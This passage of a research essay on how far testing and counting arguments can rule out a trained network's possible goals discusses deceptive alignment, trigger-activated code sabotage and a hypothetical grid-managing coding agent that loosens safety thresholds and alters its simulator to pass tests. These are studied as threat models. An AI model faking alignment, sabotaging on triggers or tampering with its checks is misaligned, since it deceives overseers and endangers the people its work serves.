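The lemma gives an upper limit, which can be higher than the exact number. For a robot that compares outcomes by a weighted sum of three features, the VC dimension is 3, and the lemma's limit for 20 comparisons is 1,351 patterns. Schläfli's formula gives the exact number, 382.

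Having few parameters doesn't guarantee a low VC dimension. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives the example of a rule with a single real parameter θ that outputs yes for an input *x* when sin(θ*x*) is positive. The class of such rules can shatter sets of any size, because a large enough θ makes the wave oscillate fast enough to fit any pattern of outputs on suitably chosen inputs. This requires unlimited precision in θ. If θ has only 65,536 possible values, there are at most 65,536 rules, which can't shatter more than 16 inputs because 17 inputs have 131,072 possible output patterns.

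For a real network the architecture keeps the VC dimension finite. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, study networks whose units respond in straight-line segments, as ReLU units do. They prove that the largest VC dimension possible with *W* parameters in *L* layers lies between

*c* × *WL* log(*W*/*L*) and *C* × *WL* log *W*,

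where *c* and *C* are fixed constants. The two limits differ only by a constant factor unless the number of layers is almost as large as the number of parameters. Depth therefore increases the variety of functions even when the number of parameters stays the same.

In the proof of the lower limit, the extra variety comes from packing many yes or no answers into the binary digits of a single parameter. The network's layers then read out the digits a block at a time. A bfloat16 parameter has only eight significant binary digits, so this works poorly on actual hardware. For a ReLU network with 8 billion parameters in 32 equally wide layers, the explicit form of the upper limit gives about 4 × 10^12, some 30 times the 1.28 × 10^11 that follows from the 16-bit format. The number format therefore gives the tighter limit for networks of this kind. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, the design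 behind current language models, because they also use exponentials and divisions.

A high VC dimension makes it harder to rule out possible goals by testing. Suppose testers put a model into many situations and record whether it behaves well in each. If the possible networks can shatter the full set of situations, tested and untested, a perfect record on the tests is compatible with every pattern of behaviour in the rest. The limits above exclude this only when there are more than 128 billion situations in total. But these are upper limits, and in practice a network may be far less able to fit arbitrary patterns. Researchers can measure that ability directly.

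### How much a trained model can hold

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random text. They drew each token independently from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token carries 11 bits and a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. Random text contains no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict it better than chance only if its parameters store information about those particular sequences. The amount stored is the information in the dataset minus the bits needed to encode the dataset using the model.

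Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on datasets of many sizes. The stored information rose with dataset size until it reached a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. They estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter for models of this type. Averaged over 16 model shapes, capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit parameters and 3.83 with 32-bit parameters, so doubling the memory raised capacity by only 9%.

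Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) reached a lower estimate in an earlier paper, *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on invented biographies, each combining a random name with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. The birth date alone has 67,200 possible values, or about 16 bits. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their size or shape. With 100 appearances, they stored about 1 bit. Mixing useless text into the training data reduced the capacity for useful facts further, by a factor of 20 in one case.

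Later measurements also depend on the task and the training. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, searched for the smallest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts without error. They found 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their larger sets. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the method of Morris and colleagues to small models that had to learn random answers to arithmetic questions, and found only about 0.785 bits. (For the small add-on networks that engineers train when fine-tuning a model, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 bits per parameter in one case.)

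If these rates held for 8 billion parameters, the total capacities would be as follows:

| Basis | Bits per parameter | Total for 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit number format | 16 | 1.28 × 10^11 |
| Random text (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 2.9 × 10^10 |
| Random facts (Basareh and colleagues) | 2.04 to 2.19 | 1.6 to 1.8 × 10^10 |
| Invented biographies (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 1.6 × 10^10 |
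| Random answers (Song and Ye) | 0.785 | 6.3 × 10^9 |

The figure of 2.9 × 10^10 bits is a large extrapolation, because the largest model whose capacity Morris and colleagues measured was 400 times smaller. They also trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but only to test a related prediction about how easily one can tell whether a given text was in the training data. That prediction was mostly accurate, which indirectly supports the capacity estimate behind it.

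Basareh and colleagues found that the number of facts their models could learn grew exponentially with the model's width. This can be consistent with a fixed rate per parameter if one counts every parameter, including those in the embedding table, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Every person, place or thing had its own row in the table, so the table grew along with the facts. In the largest case, it contained 99% of the parameters. To store all the facts alone, the remaining 4,617 parameters would have had to hold about 150 bits each, far more than fits in a 16- or 32-bit number. These results are a reason for caution in applying the fixed rate to large language models, which have a smaller share of their parameters in the embedding table. Nobody has measured whether their other parameters store information at the same rate.

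*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on facts that ranged from well known to very obscure. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. This is some evidence that larger models continue to store more facts, although the test can't determine how many bits each parameter holds.

### What a capacity measurement can bound

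The measured capacity of 2.9 × 10^10 bits is a lower limit on the variety of networks that training can produce, and the number format gives the upper limit of 1.28 × 10^11 bits. Capacity is a lower limit because, if training can put *C* bits of random data into a model, different datasets must leave the model computing different functions, and there must be at least about 2^*C* of these functions. If the extrapolation is right, the bit count for the language model with 8 billion parameters lies between the two limits. An argument by elimination must use the upper limit, because any function left off the list could be the one that the network computes.

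The measurements could also underestimate what the parameters can hold because, as Morris and colleagues point out, their training method may not find the best possible setting. *Linger and Lose* (Paudel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) compares 16-bit models with models trained in the same way whose weights, outside the first and last layers, had only three possible values. At the end of training, the three-valued models held 36% as much as the 16-bit ones at 2.5 million parameters, but only 6% as much at 50 million. Measurements during training showed that models with 25 million parameters had first learned many more facts and then lost most of them because the learning rate stayed too long in a harmful range. Measuring only the finished models would have made this loss look like a limit on storage.

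Still, experiments with lower precision suggest that most of the 16 bits add little capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding trained parameters to 8 bits did not measurably reduce capacity, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained models at 8 bits from the start. Models with up to 25 million parameters kept more than 90% of the 16-bit capacity, but those with 50 million kept only 75%.

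Developers can also lower the proven ceiling by rounding a model's parameters and releasing only the rounded version. For the model with 8 billion parameters, rounding to 8 bits each gives a ceiling of about 6.4 × 10^10 bits, half the original. Developers would have to run their tests on the rounded version too, since rounding may change behaviour in ways that a count of stored facts doesn't reveal.

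### Why the ceiling is loose for goals

All these figures count networks as different if they differ in anything they know or do, and most of those differences have nothing to do with goals. For example, 67,200 networks could differ only in the birth date they have stored for one invented person. They compute different functions, so the ceiling counts each of them separately, even if they all have the same goal of writing working software. Every other fact multiplies the count. Varying a second person's birth date as well gives 4.5 billion networks with that one goal.

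Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that support skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and those that handle language. The division is conceptual, not measured, and has no separate category for goals. Li argues that the categories differ in how far they can shrink. A model has to store an arbitrary date in full because it can't be worked out from general principles, but newer models can do the same reasoning as older ones with far fewer parameters. A goal such as "get the tests to pass" is one short rule that applies in many situations, which makes it more like a skill than a list of dates. If goals are stored like skills, they could take up a tiny part of the total. Suppose that all but 1,000 of the 29 billion bits store facts and skills. There would then be at most 2^1000 goals, and each would belong, on average, to more than 2^28,000,000,000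 different networks.

However, the capacity measurements don't show that the share is so small, and some rivals could use all the available space. A network might write good code except when it sees a text from a stored list of triggers. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a random text of 64 tokens takes about 1,130 bits to store, so 29 billion bits have room for about 25 million triggers if the network stores nothing else. Every possible list gives a different function, and such lists account for a vast number of the networks under the ceiling. Whether each list also counts as a different goal depends on whether we describe the goal briefly, as "sabotage the code when a trigger appears", or include all 25 million triggers.

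## The limit from description length

A goal's description length is the number of bits needed to specify it in some fixed language. At eight bits per character, "sabotage the code when a trigger appears" takes 320 bits, while the full list of triggers takes about 28 billion. If we had reason to think a network's goal has a short description, we could bound the possible goals far more tightly than by counting parameters, because there aren't many short descriptions.

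### Counting short programs

Suppose we write each goal as a program, a string of binary digits that a fixed computer turns into a reward function. There is one string of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2, and 2^*j* of length *j*. The number of strings with at most *k* bits is therefore

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^*k* = 2^(*k* + 1) − 1.

Each program specifies at most one goal, so at most 2^(*k* + 1) − 1 goals have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. The limit is 15 goals for 3 bits and just under 2^101 for 100 bits. The true number is lower, since some programs produce nothing and others produce the same goal as one another.

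The limit falls to 2^*k* if no program is the beginning of another, a rule that lets the computer detect where each program ends. A program of length *j* ≤ *k* is the beginning of 2^(*k* − *j*) strings of length *k*, and under this rule no two programs share any of these strings. Since there are 2^*k* strings of length *k*, and each program of at most *k* bits is the beginning of at least one, there are at most 2^*k* programs. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) bases its definition of description length on this rule.

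A short limit excludes almost all policies. The robot in the ten-room building has 1,048,576 possible policies, and a table of moves describes any of them in 20 bits. Only 2,047 programs have ten bits or fewer, so whichever language we choose, more than 99.8% of the policies have no description that short. "Always go north" might have one, but a policy with an unrelated move in each room probably doesn't.

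### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal computer output it. A universal computer can imitate any other computer when given suitable instructions. Every goal that we can write down exactly therefore has a definite Kolmogorov complexity, but its value depends on which universal computer we choose.

If a program of *c* bits can make computer U imitate computer V, then any object's complexity on U is at most *c* bits more than on V. Theorists often ignore this constant because it doesn't grow with the object. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that we can ignore it when comparing goals, in a report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training. If *c* is 10,000, a goal that takes 50 bits in one language might take 10,050 in another. We could even design a language in which the single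 digit 0 stands for any goal we like and every other program starts with 1. In every language, only a small number of goals fit under a limit of *k* bits, but which goals fit depends on the language.

Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable. Suppose some routine could calculate it for any string. We could then write a program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one whose complexity is above *n*. This program consists of the routine, a few instructions and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, yet it prints a string that no program of *n* bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no such routine exists.

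Finding a short enough program for a goal proves that the goal is within the length limit, but to eliminate a goal we would have to prove that no such program exists, and there is no general method for doing that. We can't run all the short programs and check their outputs, because some run forever and we can't always tell which. A time limit would solve this in principle, but a length limit of 100 bits would still leave about 2^101 programs to run.

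### Lengths that researchers can calculate

Researchers therefore use less powerful languages, in which they can calculate or at least bound the length. One such language lists a network's parameters one after another. Every setting of the model with 8 billion parameters then has the same length, 1.28 × 10^11 bits, so the length doesn't distinguish simple networks from complicated ones.

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) describe a network by writing out its weights, which must be whole numbers, in an alphabet of ten symbols. Some of these symbols mark repetition, so a million identical weights need only one copy and a count. A network's description length is the number of symbols in its shortest description. Each symbol carries at most about 3.3 bits, and at most about 1.1 × 10^*K* networks have descriptions of *K* symbols or fewer.

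They then consider a learner that always picks the shortest network that fits all its examples, a rule called minimum description length. Suppose the correct answers come from a program with *L* statements and *V* variables, whose values never exceed *B*. Chatterjee and Sudijono show how to turn this program into a network with a description length of at most a constant times *L*³*V*² log *B*. The learner's network can't be longer than that, since the converted program also fits the examples. If two networks disagree on at least a share ε of inputs, the chance that they agree on *n* random examples is at most (1 − ε)^*n*. There are few enough short networks that, with enough examples, probably no two of them disagree that much and still both fit. It follows that

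*n* = (*c* × *L*³*V*² ln *B* + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples are enough to keep the error rate at or below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where *c* is a fixed constant.

The examples eliminate every short rival that differs much from the truth, and nobody has to list the rivals. But the guarantee can require too many examples to be useful. One program in the paper has 11 statements and 9 variables and checks whether a number up to *N* is prime, with *B* = *N*². For *N* = 1 million, *L*³*V*² ln *B* is about 3 million. Even if *c* were 1, an error rate of 1% would require about 300 million examples, when there are only a million possible inputs. The guarantee becomes useful when *N* is much larger, because the number of examples required grows with the logarithm of *N*. But it covers only new inputs from the same distribution as the examples, and ordinary training doesn't search for the shortest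 network.

Another approach, prequential coding (short for "predictive sequential"), is based on how real networks learn. A sender and a receiver have identical untrained networks, the same training procedure and the same inputs, but only the sender has the correct labels. The sender transmits the first labels in a code based on the network's predictions, so a label to which the network gives probability 1/2 takes one bit and a label with probability 1/16 takes four. Both sides then train on those labels, and the sender uses the improved network to encode the next ones. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can reproduce the trained network without being sent any of its parameters.

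The total code length covers both the labels and the network. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by subtracting the number of bits the final network would have needed to encode all the labels. The remainder is the prequential regret. The paper proves that, if training involves no randomness, the expected regret is at least the average number of bits needed to identify the trained network among all those that the same procedure could have produced from the same inputs with different labels. We can therefore get an upper limit on this average by recording how well the network predicts the labels as it learns.

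The proof requires the network to fit its labels well without memorising them so completely that one could read them off the parameters. Yang and colleagues can't check this condition directly, so they tested whether the regret behaves as the theory predicts. Across 540 image classifiers, regret correlated at about 0.92 with the gap between training and test performance. Three networks from a second set of 99 had negative regret, which can't be a limit on a length, and all three had fitted their training data badly. Yang and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on transformers or language.

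Two further problems would remain even if it worked there. The limit is an average, so some possible networks could have much longer descriptions, and an argument by elimination has to cover those too. The description length also includes every fact the network learned, so to bound its goals, we need to separate them from the rest.

### Separating the goal from the rest of the network

Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) divides a model into three parts: a world model, which represents how things are and what would happen if the system acted; an optimization procedure, which searches for actions that achieve a given aim; and an objective, which is that aim. The model's description length is then roughly the sum of the lengths of the three parts. Hubinger argues that any system that performs well needs much the same world model and search procedure, so systems with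 different goals would differ in length mainly because of their objectives.

If this is right, nearly all of the 1.28 × 10^11 bits belong to parts that the rivals share, and only the objective's length affects the number of goals. Hubinger doesn't expect real models to look exactly like this, but he thinks the conclusions will carry over to them. He also doesn't know how large the differences in length are. He expresses how strongly training favours deceptive systems over honest ones as the number of bits by which developers are "underwater". A gap of 10 bits might be easy to close, but he thinks a gap of 10,000 could require a different way of training.

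Carlsmith makes two estimates of these lengths. The first is the number of bits needed to represent a concept such as honesty. He takes GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to have on the order of a trillion parameters. He assumes that at most 1% of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that the model represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Dividing 10 billion parameters by 10,000 concepts gives a million parameters each, or 16 million bits at 16 bits per parameter. The same assumptions give 8,000 parameters, or 128,000 bits, for the model with 8 billion parameters.

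Carlsmith calls a million parameters a maximum and thinks the estimate is conservative. But the division gives an average, so honesty could take more parameters if other concepts take fewer. Concepts can also share parameters, in which case no definite number of parameters belongs to honesty alone. Still, the estimate is reasonable as a rough indication that honesty takes up a tiny fraction of the model.

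Carlsmith's second estimate is much lower, because a capable model will have the concept of honesty whatever its goal is. Even a model that only pretends to be honest needs that concept. Making honesty the goal then requires adding only a concept pointer, an internal reference that amounts to "pursue that". Carlsmith supposes that a model has 2^50 concepts that could serve as goals. We could give each one a different 50-bit string, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits per concept on average. At one parameter per bit, 50 bits would take up one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

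Fifty bits is a generous allowance. The model with 8 billion parameters couldn't store 2^50 unrelated concepts, since it would have about one ten-thousandth of a bit for each. Most of them would have to be combinations of a smaller set of basic concepts. If that set has 10,000 members, 14 bits are enough to specify one and 42 bits are enough for three.

### How small a change can redirect a model

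These estimates assume a numbered list of concepts, which a real network doesn't have. A concept is more likely to correspond to a direction in the network's internal activity. In a layer of 4,096 units, specifying an arbitrary direction with 16-bit numbers takes 65,536 bits, far more than 50. But many of those directions are nearly identical or mean nothing, so the smallest useful change could take far fewer bits to specify.

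In a similar measurement, reported in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all 7.6 billion parameters of a language model and trained only 13 new numbers. Fixed random matrices spread the effect of these numbers throughout the network. Each number took 16 bits, so the whole change took 208 bits. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, the model solved 91% of a set of school mathematics problems, up from 76%, although another evaluation in the paper puts the starting score at 88%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions gave a score of only 83%.

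The researchers suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, perhaps by writing longer answers. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call this eliciting an ability rather than teaching a new one. To tell the two apart, they modify the prequential method so that it counts only what carries over to new examples. They also explain why eliciting can take so little data. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reply "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example may be enough to show which kind of answer the user wants.

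The 208-bit result is the nearest thing to a measured concept pointer, but it concerns mathematical skill, not goals. It still gives a strict bound, because 13 numbers of 16 bits each can produce at most 2^208 different models if the original model and the random matrices are fixed. Developers who changed a model only in this way would know that the result was one of those 2^208 models, whatever its goal. They wouldn't know whether the original model already had a bad goal, and they might not be able to teach everything they wanted with such a small change.

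### Goals built from several concepts

Most goals people would want to give an AI system involve more than one concept. A coding assistant might aim at software that works, is secure and is easy to read. With 2^50 choices for each of three concepts, there are (2^50)^3 = 2^150 such goals, so specifying one takes 150 bits. If the order of the concepts doesn't matter, the six arrangements of three different concepts give the same goal, which reduces the number of bits by only 2.6.

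Everything else in the goal adds to this. Giving each concept a 16-bit weight, to set how much security matters relative to readability, adds 48 bits. An exception, such as "unless the user asks for a quick draft, in which case aim for speed", needs one concept for the condition and one for the replacement, so it adds about 100 bits.

| Form of the goal | Bit count |
|---|---|
| One concept | 50 |
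| Three concepts | 150 |
| Three concepts with 16-bit weights | 198 |
| The same with 20 exceptions | 2,198 |
| The same with 1,000 exceptions | 100,198 |

These figures leave out the few bits needed to say how the parts fit together. Each extra exception multiplies the number of possible goals by 2^100, and the estimate for a single pointer doesn't limit the number of exceptions. If the exceptions are arbitrary texts instead of known concepts, as in the list of triggers, the total number of bits can grow until it reaches the network's capacity.

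We would therefore need a reason to think that training produces short goals. One argument, which Carlsmith finds plausible, is that a goal stored in fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work that improves the score. This may make long goals less likely, but it doesn't exclude them. He also notes that if the preference for short goals were very strong, and "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the shortest long-term goal, a model that had spent its training collecting gold coins might end up pursuing hydrogen. He is sceptical of such predictions, and common stories about how models acquire goals involve things that were important in training.

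### Does a pointer capture the whole goal?

The 50-bit estimate assumes that the network stores its goal in a separate component, and Carlsmith himself doubts that we should rely on this assumption. A system that behaves well only to gain power later has to work out when to cooperate and when to stop, and that reasoning may require parameters outside the goal component. If a goal is only a summary of behaviour, there is no component to measure, and the only strict limit is again the number of parameter settings.

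Robert Kirk, commenting on Hubinger's talk, accepts that a goal might be a short combination of known concepts but objects to treating it as separate from the world model. A deceptive system has to represent the training objective to fake pursuing it. If it can refer to that representation when it plans, an honest system can use the same reference as its goal, and the reference adds about the same description length in both systems. Kirk concludes that the honest goal need not be longer than the deceptive one.

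Another assumption is that all pointers are about the same length. Carlsmith gives the example of a network that stores "pleasure" as its 15th concept and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese appreciation of imperfect things, as its 125,355th. Pointing to the first takes 4 bits and pointing to the second takes 17. But he sees no clear reason why a concept that is complicated to represent should also need a long pointer. Pointer length doesn't change the number of possible goals, because 2^50 concepts give 2^50 possible goals however the network encodes them. Differences in length matter only if training favours short pointers, since they then affect which goals are likely.

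The most serious problem is that a short pointer can refer to a complex goal. The pointer to "what my developers want" may be no longer than the pointer to "gold", but writing out everything the developers want would take a very long document. The pointer is short because the world model contains the rest of the description. Two networks could therefore have identical pointers and still behave differently because they have learned different things about their developers.

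Hubinger suggests that a reference meant to pick out the developers' wishes might instead pick out a value stored in a computer, whatever a certain person says, or whatever the head of the company says. In training, these could all match what the developers want. He compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but might be a person. A reference that is right in every situation could take many more bits to specify than the first rough version.

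So the limit of 2^50 applies to one network whose concepts are already fixed. An investigator who could read those concepts would have a complete list of the network's one-concept goals, but one who doesn't know what the network means by "developers" or "want" also has to consider the possible meanings, which can vary in as many ways as the world model can.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

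A shorter limit leaves fewer rivals to the intended goal, but a limit that is too short excludes the intended goal as well. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information a safe objective must contain.

In their model, a designer's preferences over outcomes are too complicated to write down in full, so the designer gives an AI system a simpler reward function. The system knows how the world works and chooses whatever policy scores highest on that function. Their example is a coding agent that manages an electricity grid and earns reward for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both tricks after discovering them, but there are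 too many possible tricks to list in advance.

The theorem concerns the number of bits of information that the reward function carries about the designer's true preferences. If the system's expected performance is at least a safety threshold *v*, this number is at least

(1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*))].

Here *u* is slightly above the expected performance of a system that optimises a reward function chosen without any knowledge of the preferences. The quantity *p* is the chance that a capable system could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. This chance is averaged over the ways the world might be, and *p* is its value for the outcome that is easiest to reach. The part in square brackets is roughly the information needed to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* is there because that outcome may be impossible, so the reward function has to identify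 enough alternatives.

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, *u* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million. The expression in square brackets is then about 4 bits, and the reward function needs about 4 million bits. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic numbers to be far higher. For the coding agent, an outcome is a full record of future requests, data and test results, which might take terabytes to specify. The designer might have to cover millions or billions of these outcomes.

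The result depends heavily on the assumption that the value of each outcome is independent of all the others, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about a second blackout a minute later. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same value, but values are independent between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that *p* would stay tiny even then, because similar outcomes are about equally easy to reach. In the extreme case they analyse, whenever one outcome in a group is possible, all of them are. That seems wrong for broad groups, since an agent might have almost no chance of producing one exact sequence of events on the grid but an excellent chance of keeping the lights on somehow. If *p* for the easiest group were 1/2, the requirement in the example would fall from 4 million bits to 8.

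The theorem also assumes that the designer fixes the reward function before the system learns about its surroundings, and that the system then optimises it perfectly. Feedback during use could supply missing information, and a weaker optimiser needs less information. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, for any small amount of information there is a reward function containing that much that is useful if the system optimises it gently enough. They leave open whether the danger applies to a trained model, since such a model isn't explicitly maximising anything.

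If a safe goal needed 4 million bits, a list of all goals we can write in 150 bits would contain only unsafe ones. Testing could then eliminate every candidate, which would at least reveal the mistake, or it could leave one unsafe goal that happened to pass. To include the intended goal, we would have to raise the limit to 4 million bits and accept up to about 2^4,000,000 candidates. The network could easily hold such a goal, since 4 million bits is only 0.003% of the parameter ceiling.

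A 150-bit limit on pointers doesn't have this problem, because "what my developers want" would fit. The theorem counts all the information about preferences that goes into the objective, while the pointer estimate counts only what has to be added once the world model has most of it. But the pointer relies on the network's concepts of its developers and their wishes to hold those millions of bits, and a goal can meet the 150-bit limit whether or not those concepts are correct. The difficulty is smaller when developers want something narrow. Carlsmith points out that the intended goal may be as simple as collecting gold coins, which a short limit could include without relying on a complicated concept.

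## The limit from computational depth and run-time input

The limits so far concern what a network can store. A network can also compute only a limited number of steps in sequence during one pass, the computation that produces a single token. This restricts which goals it can pursue within a pass, but has much less effect on which goals it can have, because it can read a goal in its prompt and work out over many passes what that goal requires.

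### How many steps fit in one pass

A transformer computes in layers, each of which processes all the tokens in parallel using the results of the layer before. A longer text adds parallel work but no layers. The number of layers is only a rough measure of how much computation happens in sequence, since a layer in one design may do more than a layer in another.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead measures depth with a circuit, a set of connected gates that each perform one simple operation on at most two numbers. A network's serial depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. For example, a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output can be computed in nine steps. The first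 hidden layer takes two steps, a multiplication and the ReLU operation. The second takes four, because adding four numbers in pairs takes two more steps. The output takes three, because it has no ReLU. Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, but any circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function gives an upper limit on serial depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these limits range from 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion parameters to 11,662 for the one with 27 billion.

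Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different gates and give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with *L* layers, width *d* and a text of *S* tokens:

*L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. Suppose that the language model with 8 billion parameters has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. With its context full, one pass then takes about 32 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 2,720 steps. With a single token it takes 2,080, so a million times more text adds less than a third. By this measure, no open-source model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 steps.

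A model with more parameters isn't necessarily deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their automatic calculator on a design with 91 billion parameters that uses only about 11 billion of them for each token. The calculator gave a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for the Gemma model with 12 billion parameters.

### What a fixed number of layers can't compute

Complexity theorists usually study how a problem's difficulty grows with the input length *n*. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ if it has a fixed number of layers and its internal numbers have at most about log *n* bits.

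TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. A threshold gate can take any number of inputs and checks whether at least (or at most) *k* of them are 1. Each input length *n* has a separate circuit. The number of gates may grow like a fixed power of *n*, but the longest chain of gates may not grow. Merrill and Sabharwal use a version of the class in which a simple program must also be able to write out the circuit for any given length.

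The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. The hardest part is attention, which averages numbers from up to *n* tokens, but threshold gates can do this in a fixed number of steps. Since the number of layers is also fixed, so is the total depth. The assumption about precision is mild. For a million tokens, log₂ *n* is about 20 bits, roughly what it takes to store a position in the text, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses. If the precision doesn't grow with *n*, transformers are limited to AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits can't compute a majority vote, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026).

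Keeping track of rearrangements is a problem that probably lies outside TC⁰. Suppose five boxes stand on five shelves, and each instruction in a list moves the boxes on three of the shelves round by one place. The task is to give the final order. Following the instructions one at a time is easy, but nobody has found a way to do the task in a fixed number of parallel steps, however long the list is, or proved that no such way exists. As of August 2026, it was still unknown whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

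The theorem also applies only as inputs grow without limit, and our model never reads more than a million tokens. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate how many instructions a fixed number of layers can handle. Two rearrangements in a row are equivalent to one, so a network can combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains. A million instructions take 20 rounds. They prove that 4 log₂ *n* + 5 layers, with the logarithm rounded up, are enough for *n* instructions, so 32 layers can handle at least 64 instructions and 85 layers can handle a million.

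Trained networks behaved much as this predicts. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on an equivalent task and measured the longest list of instructions each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers. Widening the layers helped far less. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven instructions.

### Holding a goal without working it out

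Suppose the warehouse robot's goal is to get the red box back to its original shelf, and its prompt lists thousands of rearrangements. If it must choose its next move in one pass with 32 layers, it probably can't work out where the box is. The depth limit excludes goals like this in the sense that a network can't reliably pursue them in a single pass if they require a long sequence of dependent steps. Planning is a more important case. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 paper lists a standard form of AI planning among the problems that transformers can't solve exactly in one pass, assuming the usual conjectures. A network might still choose a good move most of the time by rules of thumb.

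Experiments suggest that planning within a pass is quite shallow. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) tested whether models could find paths through graphs without writing anything down. Small transformers trained from scratch learned strategies with up to three planning steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five after further training, and GPT-5.4 reached seven when the prompt contained examples. A strategy learned with five steps worked for up to eight at test time. Newer models may do better. Sheffield and colleagues note that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor from what it writes, and think greater depth may be one cause. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

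However, a network can have a goal without being able to work out in one pass how to achieve it. It needs only a concept pointer to represent "Get the red box back to its original shelf", however long the list of rearrangements is. The robot can start by writing down where the boxes are after the first instruction and continue from there. If we count goals by what the network represents, the depth limit excludes almost none of them.

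The depth limit doesn't lower the ceiling of 1.28 × 10^11 bits either, because that ceiling comes from counting the parameter settings of one architecture, and all of them already have the same depth. The limit does help to identify some single-pass policies that no setting can produce.

### Written steps, padding and repeated layers

In chain of thought, a model writes intermediate steps before it answers, and each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. This lets information from the last layer return to the first. In the five-box example, the model can write down the boxes' order after each instruction, so each pass has to apply only one rearrangement.

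*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much this adds. With a number of steps proportional to *n*, a transformer can solve every problem that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading its input once. The box problem is one of these, because the machine needs only 60 states, one for each order that the boxes can reach. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

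The proof has the transformer imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the transformer writes down the machine's state, the symbol it puts on the tape and the direction in which it moves. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the machine's current position, finds the last time the machine was there, and looks up the symbol the machine wrote. The construction assumes a slightly idealised form of attention. It shows that suitable parameters exist, but does not show that training finds them.

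Even a small increase in the number of steps makes new problems solvable. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that some problems need more than any fixed multiple of *n* steps but can be solved with about *n*^1.01. This result doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture, unlike the claim that the box problem is outside TC⁰.

The steps have to build on one another. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) proves that if a chain raises accuracy above what is possible without one, no shallow computation could have produced it, even approximately. In its experiments on problems like the one with the boxes, small transformers always answered correctly with a chain but did no better than chance when the researchers erased it.

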